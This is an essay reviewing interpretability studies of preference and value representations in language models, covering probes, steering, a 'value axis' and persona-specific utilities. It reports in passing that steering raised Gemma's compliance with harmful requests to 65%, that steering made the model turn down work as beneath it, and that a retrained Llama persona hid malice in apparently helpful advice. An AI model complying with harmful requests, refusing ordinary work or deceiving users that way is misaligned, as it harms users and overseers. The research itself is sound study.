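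A stricter test would check the size of the effect as well as its direction. If the probe measures worth in the units that Gemma uses to choose, raising a task's predicted utility by one unit should shift Gemma's choices as much as replacing the task with one whose fitted utility is one unit higher.

The same method failed in Qwen. The probe predicted Qwen's preferences slightly better than Gemma's, but steering changed how often Qwen chose a task by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering didn't help. The test used only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, which may make steering less effective. Even so, the result shows that an accurate probe doesn't always find a direction that controls choice.

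Gemma's preference vector isn't necessary for its choices either. When the experimenters erased that direction from the activations, the model made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs. Erasing a random direction often changed more choices. Other directions must carry enough information for Gemma to choose normally, so Gemma is a little like the trained rats that chose as usual with their OFC silenced. But in Gemma, the other directions can lie in the same layer, and experimenters can look for them. After removing the first direction, Gilg and colleagues fitted a new probe that predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but did badly on unfamiliar ones.

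The best direction for probing an option's value can differ from the best direction for steering. Suppose that one activation equals the value plus some noise, and another equals the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which leaves exactly the value. But if later layers take the value only from the first activation, steering along the probe's direction also changes the second, which doesn't help and may disturb something unrelated.

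Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions between these extremes:

direction ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

Δ is the difference between the average activations for texts with and without some property, such as being true. Σ describes how activations vary among texts of the same kind, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the formula cancels noise as the probe in the example does, and as λ grows, the direction it gives approaches that of Δ. The directions were compared in three language models, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally.

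In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the best direction for steering was closer to Δ than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with Δ did. The properties were truthfulness and sentiment, so these results may not extend to utilities, and a probe's direction steered Gemma very well. But in Qwen, steering with the difference between the activations for liked and disliked tasks might work better than steering with the probe's direction did.

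The same problem affects the brain research. Smith and colleagues looked for the voxel weights that best predicted people's choices from brain scans, but the next stage in the brain may combine the same activity with quite different weights. Neuroscientists can't yet test this by adding a chosen pattern of activity to thousands of neurons in a person's brain, whereas AI researchers can do the equivalent in a model in an afternoon.

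### Being on the right track

A system can also represent how well things are going for it without representing how much each option is worth. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for such a signal in Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. They use "value" to mean the chance that the model's current approach will achieve its goal, which is roughly what a critic estimates.

Researchers used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They looked at the first paragraph after the player has discovered the rule, and compared the model's activations before and after the point where the rewrite satisfies it. The average difference is a direction in the model's activation space, the value axis. This axis also separated activations before that point from those after it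 very well for 25 rules that the researchers had not used to construct it.

On competition maths problems, activity along the axis was lower in attempts where the model changed course with words like "wait", and it dropped sharply just before the change. Steering the activity upwards made the model change course less often and express more confidence in its answer, while steering it downwards had the opposite effects. If carrying on and starting again count as options, the signal helps cause the choice between them.

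Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to train 50 versions of the model, each to pick one particular word from lists of four or five. After training, the versions picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The training did not use the value axis, but it still shifted the word's position on it. When the experimenters placed each option in turn in the model's answer, the preferred word scored highest in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards. In ordinary sentences, the preferred word's score rose about 25 times as much as the scores of other words. Models told to use their preferred word for names in code also wrote fewer comments, as they did when the experimenters steered them towards high value.

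Two further results count against the explanation that training raised the word's utility and the model chose it for that reason. Training hardly changed the word's score when the word appeared in the user's list of options, before the model had answered. And when the experimenters raised the score of a word in that list, the model didn't choose it more often. The axis therefore resembles the chosen value cells in the OFC, which reflect the outcome of a choice and can't have produced it. A different direction, based on comparing paragraphs from before and after the first positive feedback, did influence selection, but raised the rate only from 37.7% to 44.1%.

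Two other studies also suggest that a signal of this general kind can affect what a model chooses. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models trained to navigate a maze of emotionally neutral symbols, some of which brought reward and others punishment. The models' internal directions for reward and punishment were nearly opposite. Steering models towards punishment made them refuse requests, report feeling worse and backtrack, even if they had never seen the maze. The training apparently used a direction that the models already contained.

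In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg (2026) used steering to attach a positive or negative pattern to one of two meaningless "zones", switched the steering off, and let the model choose between the zones. Its choices shifted in proportion to the strength of the steering, even when the visible text was identical. The effect was almost absent before preference training and emerged during it. This is good evidence that a hidden signal attached to an option can later cause a choice. But because Berg added the signal himself, the experiment does not show that similar signals produce the model's ordinary choices.

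### One scale, and its shape

The AI results also do fairly well on the common-currency test. Gilg and colleagues used one set of weights to score stories, algebra and fraud, and the scores held up on topics left out of the fitting. This shows more than overlapping brain scans do, since those show only a shared location. Steering also worked about equally well when one task was harmful and the other harmless. However, a high correlation doesn't guarantee that two equally attractive tasks from different topics get the same score, which Levy and Glimcher's stricter test requires. The maze study's reward direction is also active when models answer maths questions correctly. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), the maze study relates this direction to the common currency of neuroeconomics, but the objection to overlapping scans applies here too.

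These findings don't establish that the signals have the form of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. The tasks in Gilg and colleagues' experiment were not lotteries. Buchanan and Foster studied risk and found that every model avoided it to some degree. But they assumed that utility takes the form mean − β × (mean² + variance) and estimated only β, which is positive for a model that dislikes risk. The models saw only each investment's expected return and standard deviation (the square root of the variance), so the experiment could not show whether they weighted probabilities correctly or made Allais's pair of choices.

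*AI Wellbeing*, a study that Williams reviews, reports a zero point that separates good experiences for a model from bad ones. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function has no meaningful zero, so a real boundary would have to come from something beyond the theorem. The experimenters gave models pairs of conversations, written as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. They fitted utilities to the answers, then probes to the utilities. Williams reports that the probes predicted 82.9% of the models' comparisons, close to the 84.6% predicted by the utilities themselves.

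The constructivist's main objection to the brain data also applies to all probes of this kind, because researchers fit them to utilities derived from choices or reports. If a probe matches those utilities well on new items, the activations contain information about what the model will choose, but the model may not store it on the researchers' scale. With thousands of weights, a probe could probably have matched a stretched version of the same utilities nearly as well. Steering partly answers the objection by showing that the direction affects the model's choices, but it doesn't establish the shape of the scale.

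Williams adds that the evidence for pleasant or unpleasant states in language models doesn't distinguish them from preferences, beliefs about what is valuable, or role-play. The modest realist claim doesn't require feelings, so a preference would be enough. A belief is harder to classify, since a model could represent that people consider a task worthwhile without being more inclined to choose it. In Gemma, the steering results make the belief interpretation less likely.

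The preference vector might also measure willingness to comply. Steering along it raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. But willingness to comply alone would not explain why strong positive steering could also make the model turn down work as beneath it in open-ended conversations, or make the evil persona choose the harmless task from a pair.

### Whose utility it is

A language model's preferences can reverse after one paragraph of text. A monkey's values also change, for example when it has had enough grape juice, but it still has the same body to keep alive. Gilg and colleagues measured separate utilities for the default assistant and six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil persona. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so the predictions of a probe that had only learned the assistant's preferences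 should have correlated slightly negatively with the evil persona's utilities.

The probe fitted to the assistant's choices had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities when the experimenters applied it to activations recorded under that persona. This correlation is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation, but it is positive, whereas the assistant's own utilities correlate negatively with the evil persona's. The probe also predicted every other persona's utilities better than the assistant's own utilities did. Steering along the probe's direction moved the six personas' choices from about 5% to about 95% on average. In open-ended conversation, steering made the evil persona's answers more evil but did not have this effect on the assistant's.

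The direction therefore seems to encode something like "the current character favours this", so its meaning depends on the character, as the meaning of "my favourite food" depends on the speaker. A realist can accept this, since personas could have different utilities on a partly shared scale. But the utilities would then belong to the personas, or to the model together with its prompt. An experimenter who measures them without a persona prompt is measuring the default assistant's utilities, and would be wrong to assume that they hold for every character the model plays.

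Gilg and colleagues fitted probes to different personas and found that each probe leaned towards the persona it came from. Probes from the other personas did not lean especially towards the default assistant. If a single agent with its own preferences lay behind all the characters, every probe should lean towards that agent's preferences. The result is therefore evidence against the assistant being that agent, though an agent whose preferences nobody has measured would be harder to rule out.

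How much the personas share may also depend on how researchers create them. Gilg and colleagues retrained Qwen to be a sadist instead of describing one in a prompt. The assistant's probe then correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's, though each predicted its own persona's utilities well (0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist). In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the original model's probe still worked on retrained characters, including one that hid malice in apparently helpful advice. Until researchers can explain the difference, anyone who retrains a model after measuring its utilities will have to measure them again.
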